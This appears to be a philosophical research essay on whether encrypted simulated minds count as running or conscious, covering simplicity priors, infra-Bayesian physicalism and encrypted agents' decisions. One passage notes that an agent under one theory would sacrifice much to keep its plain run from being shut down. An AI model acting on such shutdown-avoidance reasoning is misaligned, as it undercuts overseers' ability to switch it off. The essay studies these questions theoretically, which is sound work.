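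A commenter on *celene's thoughts on consciousness* thinks that encryption adds little to the puzzle, because ordinary hardware is already far from any natural description of a mind. The commenter is right about what the machine does, but not about how hard it is to find the mapping from the hardware to such a description. Studying an ordinary computer may take a lot of work, but there is no known reason it would take exponential time.

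The encrypted mind therefore gives us no good reason to prefer option B or C to A, though either might be true for other reasons. The ciphertexts and the public key together determine the mind's beliefs, so the case does not show that physics leaves them undetermined. In the split counter, by contrast, the memory of one device does not determine the count.

Gottesman's trick even gives the all-knowing being a way to learn what the encrypted mind believes. One reader of Taylor's argument pointed out that the being could encrypt a copy of itself under the same public key and examine the mind from inside. To observe several minds with different keys, the copy would need a layer of encryption for each key. If each layer slowed the computation by a factor of a million, observing three minds would take 10^18 times as long as an unencrypted run. The copy would know what all three minds believed,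 but it could not efficiently tell the original being.

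## How much weight does a simplicity prior give an encrypted copy?

We can ask how much weight to give an encrypted machine's run of an agent's algorithm, instead of whether the machine runs it at all. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney weights observers by program length, much as Millhouse ranks mappings. The name UDASSA combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under that assumption, we regard our present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, where moments with more weight are more likely to be drawn.

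### A program that picks out one observer

An observer's weight depends mainly on the shortest program that outputs the observer's experience. Finney suspects that for observers like us, this program has two parts. The first generates a universe and the second picks the observer out of it. If the parts are u and s bits long, the weight is about

2^−(u + s).

Two observers in the same universe share the first part, so they differ only in s. If one takes 20 more bits to pick out, that observer gets about a millionth of the other's weight. The weights of exact copies add up, because each copy has its own program.

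*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) applies a simplicity prior to a thought experiment. A scientist scans a philosopher's brain and simulates the philosopher in an identical room, and neither version can tell which one it is. A red door leads to a large reward for the original and a torturous death for the copy. The philosopher takes it. A program that picks out the copy must recognise electric currents in a chip, then work through layers of software to find the simulated neurons. Those layers take far more than 20 bits to describe, so the odds of being the original are much better than a million to one.

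Encryption would be one more layer, though Leuenberger does not discuss it. A commenter in the 2014 discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* had already proposed that a mind under FHE is conscious, with a weight that falls exponentially as the decryption key gets longer. With a 128-bit key, it would count 2^−128 times as much as an unencrypted copy, or about 3 parts in 10^39.

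### Writing the key in or searching for it

None of these works derives that figure, but we can estimate it roughly from the definitions. Suppose the security parameter is 128 and the owner's software expanded the secret key from a 128-bit random seed. A program that picks out the encrypted mind needs routines for generating keys and decrypting, which take a few thousand bits. We can leave these bits out for now, because their number doesn't depend on the seed's length. The program also needs the seed, which it can get in two ways.

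One is to write the seed into the program. This costs 128 bits and gives the commenter's figure.

The other option is to search for the key. The program tries every possible seed, generates a pair of keys from each, and stops when the public key matches the real one. If nobody kept the public key, the program can instead test each secret key on the encrypted key bits that the evaluator holds for bootstrapping, since the right secret key is the one that decrypts them to itself. The search takes about 2^128 steps, but its instructions might add only a few dozen bits to the program. Writing in a 1,000-bit seed would add 1,000 bits, while the search instructions would still add a few dozen.

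The universal distribution does not penalize running time, so a copy encrypted with FHE loses almost no weight as its key gets longer, and the commenter's formula does not hold for it. The formula fits the one-time pad better, because a program that decrypts a million-bit record has to contain all million bits of the pad, unless it can find a copy of the pad somewhere in the world.

The search for the key is short to describe and slow to run, like the mapping that treats a rock as a clock. But the rock's mapping carries out the algorithm itself, whereas the search only finds a key, which is then used to decrypt the machine's states.

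### Charging for time

To close the gap, we can make programs pay for their running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare two ways of doing this. The first uses a measure due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time t to the program's length |p|:

cost = |p| + log₂ t.

The first prior gives a program p that is |p| bits long and runs for t steps a weight of 2^−|p|/t. Under this prior, the outputs that no program can produce within T steps have a total weight of at most 1/T. The second is Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior from 2002. Filan and colleagues show that it gives a program a weight of about 2^−2|p|/t, so for the same running time, each extra bit of length divides the weight by about four instead of two.

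The table gives the penalty for encryption in bits, excluding fixed overhead. The penalty includes only the time spent reading the mind from a world that the program already has.

| How the program gets the seed | Length alone | Levin's measure | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains all 128 bits | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Contains 64 bits and searches for the rest | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| Searches for all 128 bits | About 0 | 128 | 128 |

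Levin's measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Leaving one seed bit out of the program saves one bit of length but doubles the time needed to search for the seed, which adds one bit back, so the total stays at 128 bits. Schmidhuber's prior gives more weight to a program that searches for the seed than to one that contains it.

The penalty depends on how hard the encryption is to break, not on the length of the key. If the owner drew the key in the CKKS example directly instead of expanding it from a seed, writing it into the program would take about 52,000 bits. But the best known attack would still take about 2^128 steps, so Levin's measure penalizes a program that runs the attack by only about 128 bits. A faster attack would reduce the penalty even if nobody ever discovered it, because the weight depends on the best program that exists. Nobody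 has proved that learning with errors is hard, so 128 bits is only an upper estimate.

The penalty also depends on the type of computer. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search 2^128 seeds in about 2^64 steps, so the penalty drops to about 64 bits if the prior counts quantum steps.

The table also leaves out the time spent generating the universe, but both priors, as Filan and colleagues define them, penalize the running time of the whole program. The first part of Leuenberger's program computes every event since the big bang at the Planck scale, which is far smaller than any known particle. One second contains about 2^144 units of Planck time, so even at one step per unit, the program would need about 2^202 steps to reach the present. If testing each seed takes a billion steps, the key search adds about 2^158 steps, which raises the logarithm of the total running time by less than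 a trillionth of a bit.

If we count the computation needed to generate the whole universe, searching for a 128-bit seed adds almost nothing to the total penalty, even under Levin's measure. The 128-bit penalty applies only if we treat the world as given and count only the computation needed to read the mind from it. That is a reasonable way to judge a mapping, but UDASSA doesn't weight observers that way, even with a time penalty added.

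### Taylor's use of the speed prior

In the discussion of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a reader asked Taylor why it matters whether a mind's beliefs can be computed in polynomial time. Taylor answered that some process produces our experiences, and a speed prior leads us to expect that process to be fairly efficient. When we see the result of a hard computation, such as mining bitcoin, we assume that the computation happened somewhere. Taylor therefore thinks that someone who reasons with a speed prior will tend to believe that reality contains higher-level information as well as particles, which would make an encrypted mind's beliefs easy to find.

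By the figures above, a reality that kept a readable record of every encrypted mind would save at most 128 bits for each of them. Stating the law that creates these records also takes bits, so under Levin's measure the richer reality better explains an encrypted mind's experience only if the law adds fewer bits than the search it replaces. If simulating the universe already takes more computation than the search, removing the search saves almost nothing.

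Another reader asked whether Taylor's speed prior predicts that we will never build a quantum computer so large that simulating it takes more than 99 per cent of the work of simulating us. On an ordinary computer, the best known general methods take about twice as long for each quantum bit added, so a prior that penalised this time would make such a machine much less probable. Taylor replied that the speed prior does not make this prediction, but that the matter is complicated. The question also raises a problem for the argument about encryption, because if reality runs on an ordinary computer that can simulate large quantum systems, a key search takes little computation by comparison.

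Another objection was that no program can calculate the universal distribution's weights exactly, so they would not be real if only efficiently computable facts were real.

### A wearer of the key beside the machine

The program can also copy the key from wherever it exists in the world. In the story about Bob and Debra, employees wear the keys to their encrypted workers. Suppose Debra stands within a metre of her machine. A sphere with a radius of one metre contains about four billion cubic millimetres, so specifying the position of her key to the nearest millimetre takes 32 bits. Her worker's weight relative to an unencrypted copy is then 2^−32 instead of 2^−128, again ignoring the fixed overhead.

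If Debra walks ten metres away, the address takes 42 bits and the weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. Each further doubling of the distance adds three bits. At about four million kilometres, roughly eleven times the distance to the Moon, the address takes 128 bits. Beyond that, writing the seed into the program takes no more bits than pointing to the key, so moving the key further away no longer lowers the weight.

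A prior that penalizes the time needed to extract the mind from a given world therefore has much the same result as the idea that consciousness fades as the key moves away. Taylor found that idea implausible.

A program can also specify a location by searching for what is there. A commenter on *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* suggested that a program might use the instruction "find observer #2345671 in universe #3". Similarly, a program could look for the nearest object that works as a key to this machine. The instruction has the same length at any distance, so Debra's location does not matter under a prior on length alone. But the program has to check every position on the way, and under Levin's measure this search adds about as many bits as the address would.

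The program might need fewer bits if it listed only the objects that look like keys. Leuenberger points out that once a program can recognise minds, the number of bits needed to choose one grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds. Likewise, in a world with a billion stored keys, choosing one would take about 30 bits, however far away it was. But the encrypted copy's weight would then fall when strangers made keys for their own machines, which is no more plausible than its falling when Debra leaves the room.

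Destroying the key has little effect, because the first part of Finney's program generates the universe's whole history and the second part can read the key from a time when it still existed. Specifying one second in the past year takes about 25 bits. If Debra's key was within a metre of the machine at some point that year, the program can find it with about 57 bits, fewer than the 128 needed to write the seed into the program.

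### Is 2^−128 a reasonable weight?

An encrypted run that decrypts correctly at every step and responds correctly to every intervention seems to deserve more than 3 parts in 10^39 of the weight of an unencrypted run. At that weight, it would take 2^128 encrypted workers to count as much as one unencrypted worker. Leuenberger, who interprets the weight as a quantity of consciousness, says that if it were low enough, we would not have to worry about exploiting simulated minds. Taylor's imagined company could then remove nearly all of its workers' moral importance by encrypting them, and still get exactly the same work.

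But someone who accepts Leuenberger's reasoning has already accepted larger penalties than this. If an ordinary simulator's software takes 10,000 bits to interpret, an unencrypted simulated mind has a weight of 2^−10,000 relative to the brain it copies. A 128-bit key adds little to those 10,000 bits. The decryption routine, which the calculations above left out, also adds a fixed number of bits, more than the key does. A reader who finds 2^−128 absurd for an encrypted run therefore has a reason to reject the weights for unencrypted software too.

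The fixed part of the program length also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, points out that each one gives a different universal distribution, and that computability theory does not single out one machine as the right one. A machine with a built-in decryption instruction would shorten the routine from thousands of bits to a few. The distributions agree up to a constant factor, but that factor can easily exceed 2^128. Since the factor does not depend on the key, we can say how the weight changes as keys get longer, but the weight of any one encrypted machine has no definite value until we choose a universal machine.

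The memory and time an encrypted run uses also affect its weight. Finney, following a proposal by Wei Dai, takes an observer's share of the weight to depend on the fraction of the universe's resources that the observer uses. On this view, we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or greatly speeded-up minds, unless such minds are correspondingly more numerous. Encryption makes a computation larger and slower, which increases its weight. Suppose the encrypted copy needs 100 times as much memory and takes a million times as long. It then takes up 100 million times as much space and time, or about 2^27, so a program needs about 27 fewer bits to locate it. If the program can search for the key, so that the key adds almost no bits, and we again ignore the fixed overhead, the encrypted copy has about 100 million times the weight of the unencrypted one.

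Lopez, the commenter who proposed replacing the conscious mind in Taylor's argument with a robot, treats the choice of mapping as part of an agent's prior beliefs, not as a fact about the world. Lopez compares it to temperature, which is technically subjective, though agents with limited knowledge agree on it in practice. On this view, 2^−128 would describe how strongly an agent should expect to be the encrypted copy, not the degree to which the machine was running the algorithm.

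The time term in Levin's measure reflects how hard it is for an outsider to find the mapping, not whether one exists. Suppose a computer stores every 128-bit word of its memory XORed with the same fixed 128-bit mask. A computer's memory usually contains many words that are all zeros, and each of these is stored as the mask itself, so a short program can find the mask almost at once. Levin's measure therefore adds very little for the mask and about 128 bits for FHE, although a 128-bit secret correctly decodes either machine's states.

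## Does infra-Bayesian physicalism count an encrypted agent as running?

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), Kosoy and Appel's theory of naturalized induction, the universe runs a program, roughly, if physical history would have been different had the program's output been different. This test does not use a mapping from physical states to an algorithm's states. In 2022 Kosoy argued that, by this test, if a person named Alice were uploaded and encrypted, she would experience nothing inside the encryption.

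### Sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with a single probability distribution. This works well if one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent that is part of the world is too small to hold a complete model of it. Filan and Kosoy discuss an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it knows nothing about the bits on odd days. If it treats the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, it may never learn the even-day pattern.

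An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions instead. For the odd days, the set can contain every possible distribution, and the agent chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable one. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases like this, where no definite probability applies.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

An IBP hypothesis covers both physics and programs. Φ is its set of possible physical histories. Each hypothesis can describe these in its own terms, such as particles or fields, and a history can cover all of space and time. Γ is the set of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program on some list. For example, one computational universe assigns 1 to a program that tests whether a certain large number is prime, another assigns 0, and the agent may not know which is right.

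The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical history. Θ relates the two. For example, if a laptop is about to print the result of the prime test, every distribution in Θ gives zero weight to pairs in which the program outputs 1 and the laptop prints 0. For technical convenience, the weights in a distribution may add up to less than one, and reducing any of the weights in a distribution in Θ gives another distribution in Θ.

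IBP adds a third item, α, to represent which programs are running. It is a set of computational universes consistent with the physical history. If a program has the same output in all of them, the history fixes that output and the program counts as running. If the output is 0 in some and 1 in others, the program doesn't count as running.

The bridge transform, Br, turns Θ into a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x). A distribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

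1. Every triple to which θ gives weight has y in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the result pr(χ(s∗θ)) belongs to Θ.

We can read the second condition from the inside out. The function s changes the outputs of programs, for instance by setting the prime test's output to 0 regardless of its real value. The operation s∗ makes this change to y in every triple and leaves α and x alone. Next, χ deletes the triples whose new y is not in α. Finally, pr drops α, leaving weights on pairs (y, x), and Θ must allow these weights. So if α leaves a program's output open, the hypothesis must still allow the result when we change that output and keep the physical history the same.

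This is why IBP needs sets of distributions. If a hypothesis were a single distribution, it would fix the probability of each output, so moving weight from one output to another would give a result outside the hypothesis. Almost every program would then count as running.

The formula is simple for a program with a one-bit output if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output but knows how each output would affect physics. Let P₀ be the distribution over physical histories if the output is 0, and P₁ the distribution if it is 1. The greatest probability that the program is not running is

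1 − d(P₀, P₁),

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It equals 1 if no history is possible under both, and 0 if the distributions are the same.

An agent can use the same test to find itself, since its source code is a program that takes a record of past observations and actions and returns the next action. In the interview, Kosoy gives the example of a hypothesis about a red room. The agent considers what would happen if its program responded to seeing a red room by lifting its left hand, or by lifting its right. If the hypothesis predicts different physical histories in the two cases, then the hypothesis implies that the agent will see a red room.

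### Kosoy's argument about Alice

Kosoy made her argument in a comment on Aaronson's blog post about the encrypted emails. It goes as follows.

1. Alice experiences something if and only if the universe runs the program "Alice" with that experience as its input.
2. The universe runs a program if physical history would differ when the program's output differed.
3. We work out what would differ from Alice's own model of physics and mathematics. If she knows Maxwell's equations, for example, her model connects a program that simulates them to the real electromagnetic field.
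4. Alice cannot predict how the encrypted computer's states depend on what her program does. In her model, those states are more or less random.

Kosoy concludes that Alice should not expect to experience anything inside the encryption. She allows a possible exception if Alice knows the decryption key or has enough computing power in her own mind to find it by brute force.

Kosoy calls this argument an informal sketch but thinks IBP could make it rigorous. None of the post's 190 comments replies to it. In a second comment, she adds that people inside black holes, real or simulated, probably have no experiences either. She guesses that the theory should define physical history by what is observable at the outer boundary of spacetime, and nobody can feasibly work out from there what happens inside a black hole.

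### A one-bit illustration

The following illustration reduces encryption to a single bit. Let y be the output of a program that stands for Alice, and let k be a key bit. The only physical record is the bit

x = y XOR k.

Suppose Alice knows that k is 0. For the program not to count as running, we would need a triple such as y = 0, α = {0, 1} and x = 0. Let s set the output to 1. Since 1 is in α, χ keeps the triple, so the program now outputs 1 while the record is 0. Θ does not allow this combination because it is impossible when the key is 0, and that rules out the original triple. The set α can therefore contain only the actual output, so the program counts as running.

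If k is instead the result of a fair coin toss, x is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the program outputs. Changing the output from 0 to 1 gives a distribution that the hypothesis allows. So α can be {0, 1}, and the program need not be running.

| What Alice's model contains | Probability that x = 1 if y = 0 | Probability that x = 1 if y = 1 | Greatest probability that the program is not running |
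|---|---|---|---|
| The key is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The key is 0 with probability 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The key is a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row matches step 4 of Kosoy's argument, but this depends on leaving the key out of the physical history. Suppose the key bit is also stored in the world, so the history contains both x and k. The pair (x, k) is then 00 or 11 if the program outputs 0, and 01 or 10 if it outputs 1. No history is possible under both outputs, so the program is running, even though Alice still doesn't know k.

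Kosoy's conclusion therefore requires both that Alice not know the key and that her model leave out the place where the key is stored. Since a history can cover all of space and time, that place could be another galaxy or a disk destroyed last year. In the email scenario, the owner of the emails has the key, so if Alice's model includes the owner's computer, IBP counts her encrypted program as running. Kosoy's remark about black holes would restrict what belongs to physical history, but she doesn't propose a similar restriction for encryption.

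The answer also depends on how Alice represents her uncertainty about the key. She could have two hypotheses, that the key is 0 and that it is 1, each with probability 1/2. Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and average the results. The program is running under both hypotheses, so it is running overall. If Alice instead has a single hypothesis in which the key is random, the program need not be running.

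A simplicity prior does not clearly favour either representation. With a 128-bit key, each hypothesis that specifies the key is 128 bits longer than one that describes the key only as random, so it gets about 2^−128 times the weight. But there are 2^128 such hypotheses, so together they have the same weight as the single hypothesis, up to a constant factor.

### A public key and a limited reasoner

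Real FHE also has a public key, which fixes the secret one. Suppose Alice's model includes the public key but no readable copy of the secret key. Let d be the output of a second program, which searches for the secret key that fits the public key and returns k. The physical record is then

x = y XOR d.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power knows what the search returns. If d is 0, the first row of the table applies, and Alice's program is running.

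A reasoner with limited computing power has to leave d open, because the search takes far too long. Its computational universes assign outputs to both programs, so there are four: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with y written first. If x is 0, the history is compatible with 00 and 11, so α can be {00, 11}. The physical record shows that the two programs have the same output, but not what that output is. Kosoy and Appel's definition allows for this, which they call entanglement between computations, so Alice's program need not be running.

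This reasoner's verdict changes if a readable secret key appears anywhere in the modelled history. Decrypting with the key is fast, so even a limited reasoner can then work out how the ciphertexts depend on Alice's output.

Alice can read the encrypted key bits used for bootstrapping only if her program is running, so we cannot settle whether it is running by saying that reading them meets Kosoy's exception. An IBP agent also chooses its whole policy in advance, as Kosoy explained to Filan, so the relevant model is the one Alice starts with.

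### Three further cases

Suppose first that nobody ever decrypts the output. If a readable secret key ever existed and the model includes it, Alice's program is running. Erasing the output or the key later makes no difference, because the history still contains the key. This agrees with Taylor's conclusion that destroying a distant key cannot affect an encrypted mind. If the ciphertexts and the public key formed by chance and no readable secret key ever existed, the program is running for an unlimited reasoner but need not be for a limited one.

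Suppose somebody decrypts the result a year later. That person has the key, so a detailed enough history contains the key, and the whole encrypted run counts. A less detailed history might contain only the printed answer, in which case much less of the run counts.

For example, suppose encrypted Alice chooses the left or right door in a simulated building, then answers a yes-or-no question about the room behind it. The computer prints only her answer, "yes". She could have chosen either door, as long as she was disposed to say "yes" about the room behind it, and her answer about the other room could have been anything. The set α contains all these possibilities, so the printed answer doesn't determine which door she chose or what she would say about either room.

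IBP also has a rule that an agent takes responsibility for an action only if its remembered history is real, which means that the universe ran its program at every earlier step of that history. Kosoy introduced this rule so that agents could trust their memories and learn from them. If the model contains only the printed "yes", Alice's choice of door is not among the steps the universe definitely ran, so her memory of making it does not count as real.

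Finally, suppose Alice's program is obfuscated but her actions are not, so anyone can see her choose the left door and hear her say "yes". Both actions would have been visibly different if her program had responded differently, so her program is running at both steps. What she would have said in the right-hand room remains open. These conclusions don't depend on what happens inside the obfuscated program.

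The table compares these verdicts with those of accounts that map internal states, such as Chalmers's, assuming that the model includes whatever is listed in the first column.

| Case | IBP, unlimited reasoner | IBP, limited reasoner | Mapping of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decrypted, no readable secret key at any time | Running | Need not be running | Running |
| Never decrypted, secret key existed at some time | Running | Running | Running |
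| Decrypted later | Running | Running | Running |
| Obfuscated, actions in the clear | Running | Running | Depends on the obfuscator |

### What IBP counts that a mapping does not

IBP handles Putnam's rock better than the simple mapping account. If a chess program had chosen a different move, the rock would still have warmed in the sun the same way, so the rock does not run the program. A table matching the rock's states to the program's doesn't change this, because someone would have to write a different table for a different move.

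This works only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. If its hypothesis already fixes an output, every computational universe in α has that output, and the program counts as running. For example, everyone knows that 10 follows 01 in the two-bit counter, so in everyone's model the universe runs the counter, whether or not it contains a rock. The triviality argument therefore applies again to programs whose results the agent already knows.

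IBP also doesn't distinguish between algorithms that the agent knows to be equivalent. If the agent knows that a detailed simulation of a reasoner and a shortcut always give the same answers, a visible answer fixes both outputs, so both programs count as running even if the machine uses only the shortcut. To ask whether the machine carries out the detailed simulation, we would have to treat the simulation's intermediate steps as separate programs and test whether any physical facts depend on their results.

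Two readers of Aaronson's post suggested criteria closer to the mapping accounts. Peter asked whether an encrypted mind deserves moral concern because a short key makes it easy to translate, even if nobody can find that key. The other, phi, proposed judging an encrypted mind by the length of the shortest description of the translation, much as Millhouse does. By that criterion, an encrypted mind counts as real whether or not Alice can find the key.

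IBP also differs from UDASSA, in which the weights of exact copies add up. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies of a program is not well defined. A computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires, might count as one copy or two. In IBP, the universe either runs a program on a given input or does not, perhaps with some probability. So if an unencrypted Alice has already received a series of inputs, an encrypted Alice who receives the same series adds nothing.

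### Can IBP say that a program is not running?

In the original theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it is not. Kosoy explains in the interview that any description of the world might turn out to be incomplete. For example, there may be some finer structure beneath quantum fields that runs further programs. Accordingly, whenever Br(Θ) allows some α, it also allows every smaller α that still contains y. In the example with the random key, it allows α = {0, 1}, but also α = {0} when the output is 0.

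So the original version cannot fully support Kosoy's conclusion. At most, it shows that nothing in Alice's model guarantees that her encrypted program is running. Kosoy's stronger claim, that Alice has no experiences, requires a theory that can show the program is not running.

Marcus Ogren published such a version in April 2025, with mathematics by Kosoy. A program still counts as running if every computational universe in α agrees on its output, but the bridge transform keeps different distributions. Ogren ranks one distribution above another if they are the same except that the first has larger sets α. The new "conservative" transform starts with only the highest-ranked distributions, then adds those obtained by mixing them or by changing outputs within α. With the random key, every highest-ranked distribution has α = {0, 1}, so the revised theory implies that Alice's program is not running,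 as Kosoy argued. With the known key, the theory still implies that it is running.

The original theory also required that an agent never prefer fewer programs to run. Kosoy and Appel had found this requirement odd, since people can easily imagine worlds they would rather did not exist, and Ogren's version removes it.

But the revision gives up a useful property of the original theory, in which the bridge transform only rules out possibilities as an agent learns more. In the original, an agent that doesn't know where the key is stored leaves open whether the program is running, and concludes that it is running once it finds out. Under the revised theory, the same agent first concludes, wrongly, that the program is not running, and reverses that conclusion when it learns where the key is stored.

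Learning a purely mathematical fact can have the same effect. Suppose no physical fact depends on a certain program and the agent has no idea what the program outputs. Under the revised theory, the program does not count as running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, α can contain only universes in which the output is 1, so the program now counts as running. Ogren explains this by saying that an agent cannot be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something has computed it.

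Ogren says the biggest remaining gap in IBP is the lack of a theory of how physicalist agents learn. No later work appears to apply either version to FHE in detail.

### Is it a fault that the verdict depends on what the agent knows?

Under IBP, two people can disagree about what a machine is running without either being wrong. Debra has the key to her encrypted worker, so the worker's program is running in her model. Bob has never heard of Debra and his model lacks the key, so in his model the program need not be running, and under Ogren's version he would conclude that it is not.

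They could resolve this disagreement by sharing what they know about the physical world. Debra's key is stored in an object or in her brain. Once Bob learns this, his model should include the key even if he never sees it, and he should agree that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel suggest something similar about facts in general. When an agent learns a fact about a program, its own physical state comes to depend on that fact. Anyone who knows that the agent is rational should then agree that the fact is physically realised. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that IBP agents always reach agreement in this way.

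If no readable key has ever existed, two people can agree about every physical detail and still reach different verdicts, because only one of them can carry out the search for the key. This is not unusual for a theory of what an agent should expect, since we also accept that someone who has not yet done a long calculation can reasonably be unsure of its result.

As an implementation criterion, though, IBP has the odd consequence that a program can start to count as running in a stranger's model when the stranger discovers a fast way to solve learning with errors, even though the evaluator goes through the same states and responds to every intervention as before. The discovery changes what the stranger can work out about the machine, but it is hard to see how it could change what the machine is doing, let alone whether Alice experiences anything.

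Nobody could use a record of the run to check Kosoy's prediction that Alice experiences nothing, either. Anyone who decrypted the record would find Alice's reactions to the emails. But decrypting it requires the key, and in a history that contains the key, her program was running all along. The prediction can therefore hold only for runs that nobody ever decrypts.

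## What should an agent believe and do if it may be run encrypted?

Suppose a company runs an agent's program openly on one computer and under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) on a thousand others. All 1,001 runs start from the same state and receive the same inputs. Each encrypted run has its own secret key, which the company destroys after the runs start. The agent knows all this, but not which run it is in.

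Most discussions of encrypted minds are about what an outsider should think of them. No published work appears to work out fully what the agent itself should believe and do, so we have to apply general theories of belief and choice that were not written with encryption in mind.

### Can the agent tell from the inside?

Because the commuting square holds at every step, each state of an encrypted run decrypts to the plain run's state at the same step, as Lampinen and colleagues also note. The 1,001 runs start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so their decrypted traces are identical.

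Any test that the agent carries out on itself, such as checking its arithmetic, looking for gaps in its memory or attending closely to its own thinking, is part of its program. As long as the inputs match, the result is the same in all 1,001 runs. Whatever the agent observes was equally likely in every run, so by Bayes's rule it leaves the agent's odds of being encrypted unchanged. A reader of Aaronson's 2022 post asked whether someone in an encrypted simulation could look for signs of it. Aaronson replied with checks that outsiders could make, such as debugging the computer.

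This argument holds only if the encryption scheme is exact. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) uses CKKS, an approximate scheme. Under CKKS, an agent might repeat a calculation with a known answer and find small errors that its program should not produce.

The inputs must also be the same. If encryption makes the agent run a million times slower and the agent can see a clock on the company's wall, the clock will advance by more than eleven days for each second the agent would take unencrypted. To keep the runs alike, the company has to give them all a simulated clock.

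An agent's inputs can also mislead it about whether it is encrypted. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) describes a scenario in which simulated people try to escape their simulators by moving into an encrypted world of their own. Because the simulators control the hardware, they can intercept the people's data and put the people into a different simulation. The people would then wrongly believe they were safely encrypted.

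### How likely is it that the agent is encrypted?

The agent cannot tell by observation whether it is encrypted, so its credence depends on its prior and on its implementation criterion. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* discusses a principle of indifference among observers who cannot tell themselves apart. Under this principle, if all 1,001 runs count, the agent should give each the same probability, and its credence that it is encrypted is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent.

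A weight based on description length gives a very different answer. If each encrypted run counts 2^−128 times as much as the plain one, the credence is

1,000 × 2^−128 / (1 + 1,000 × 2^−128),

or about 3 in 10^36. This leaves out the decryption routine, which would make the credence lower still. For the credence to reach one half, encryption would have to add less than ten bits to the description, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Even under a prior that ignores running time, the decryption routine alone is far over that limit, except on an unusual universal machine.

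In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), all that matters is whether a computation is instantiated "anywhere in the universe in any way", as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* puts it, so there is no probability of being in one run and not another. The closest the agent can get to a credence is to ask whether the encrypted runs would count as instantiating the computation if there were no other runs. They would count if the agent's model includes the keys from before the company destroyed them. If the model leaves the keys out, the encrypted runs would not count under the revised theory, and the agent should be certain that it is not encrypted.

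| Rule | Credence of being encrypted |
|---|---|
| Count every run equally | 99.9% |
| Weight each encrypted run by 2^−128 | About 3 in 10^36 |
| IBP, with the keys in the model | No value |
| Revised IBP, without the keys in the model | 0 |

The two versions of the model differ in practice if the company switches off the plain run at noon and lets the others continue until midnight. The agent has a future until midnight if its model includes the keys, but otherwise its history may stop at noon. The original theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* assigns a selfish agent whose history stops early the loss of the worst possible continuation, so such an agent would sacrifice a great deal to keep the plain machine on. An agent that counts runs equally would treat the noon shutdown as the end of one run in 1,001.

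In reality, an agent would rarely know how many encrypted runs there were. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the company never started any. If it applies the principle of indifference only within each possibility, its credence that it is encrypted is about 50 per cent. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* mentions a further assumption, that a hypothesis is more likely if it implies more copies of you. This gives the possibilities weights of 1 and 1,001, and the credence rises to 1,000/1,002, or 99.8 per cent. Under the same assumption, even a one-in-a-million credence that the company had started a million encrypted runs would rise to about 50 per cent. The agent could never test this from the inside, so someone could change its beliefs drastically just by making the suspicion plausible.

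### Choosing when nobody will decrypt the output

The agent can choose without finding out which run it is in. Under functional decision theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a function and choose the output with the best results. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that one function can have many instances, which all vary together in the theory's counterfactuals. If you play a game against an exact copy of yourself, you choose for both players. Similarly, the agent chooses for all 1,001 runs, because they compute the same function on the same inputs.

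In the encrypted runs, the agent's choice has no effect that anyone outside can notice. It doesn't even change the timing, because the evaluator takes the same number of steps whatever the agent decides.

An agent that cares only about outside effects can therefore choose as if it were the plain run, even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is not. Suppose it can bet on being the plain run, winning £1 if right and losing £1,000 if wrong, with all payments made outside. If it accepts, every run accepts. The plain run wins £1, and nobody can collect from the others because nobody can read their bets. The agent should therefore accept, even though its credence seems to imply an expected loss of about £999.

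The answer changes if the agent cares about what happens inside the encryption, which it can do without having feelings. Suppose it controls a simulated robot in a simulated room. It can spend the next hour writing a report, which is worth 100 units to people outside, or tidying the room, which it values at 1 unit for each run in which the room is tidy.

| How the agent counts tidy rooms | Value of tidying | Better choice |
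|---|---|---|
| It cares only about outside effects | 0 | Report |
| Every run counts equally | 1,001 | Tidy |
| Each encrypted run counts 2^−128 | About 1 | Report |
| IBP | 1 | Report |

The value in the last row is 1 because IBP does not count copies. The agent's decision in this example depends entirely on how it counts encrypted runs, and no experiment could show that it had counted wrongly.

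### Choosing when someone will decrypt the output

If somebody will decrypt the result, an encrypted agent's choice has consequences like any other. Peter, another reader of Aaronson's post, describes a thought experiment common in his social circle. You want to know whether some private evidence would persuade me, but you don't want to show it to me. You send me an encrypted copy, I run an upload of my mind on it under the same encryption, and you decrypt the verdict. If you then act on the verdict, the encrypted version of me has as much reason to judge carefully as I would have in person. It can also infer that it is encrypted, because it is reading evidence that nobody has shown to the unencrypted version.

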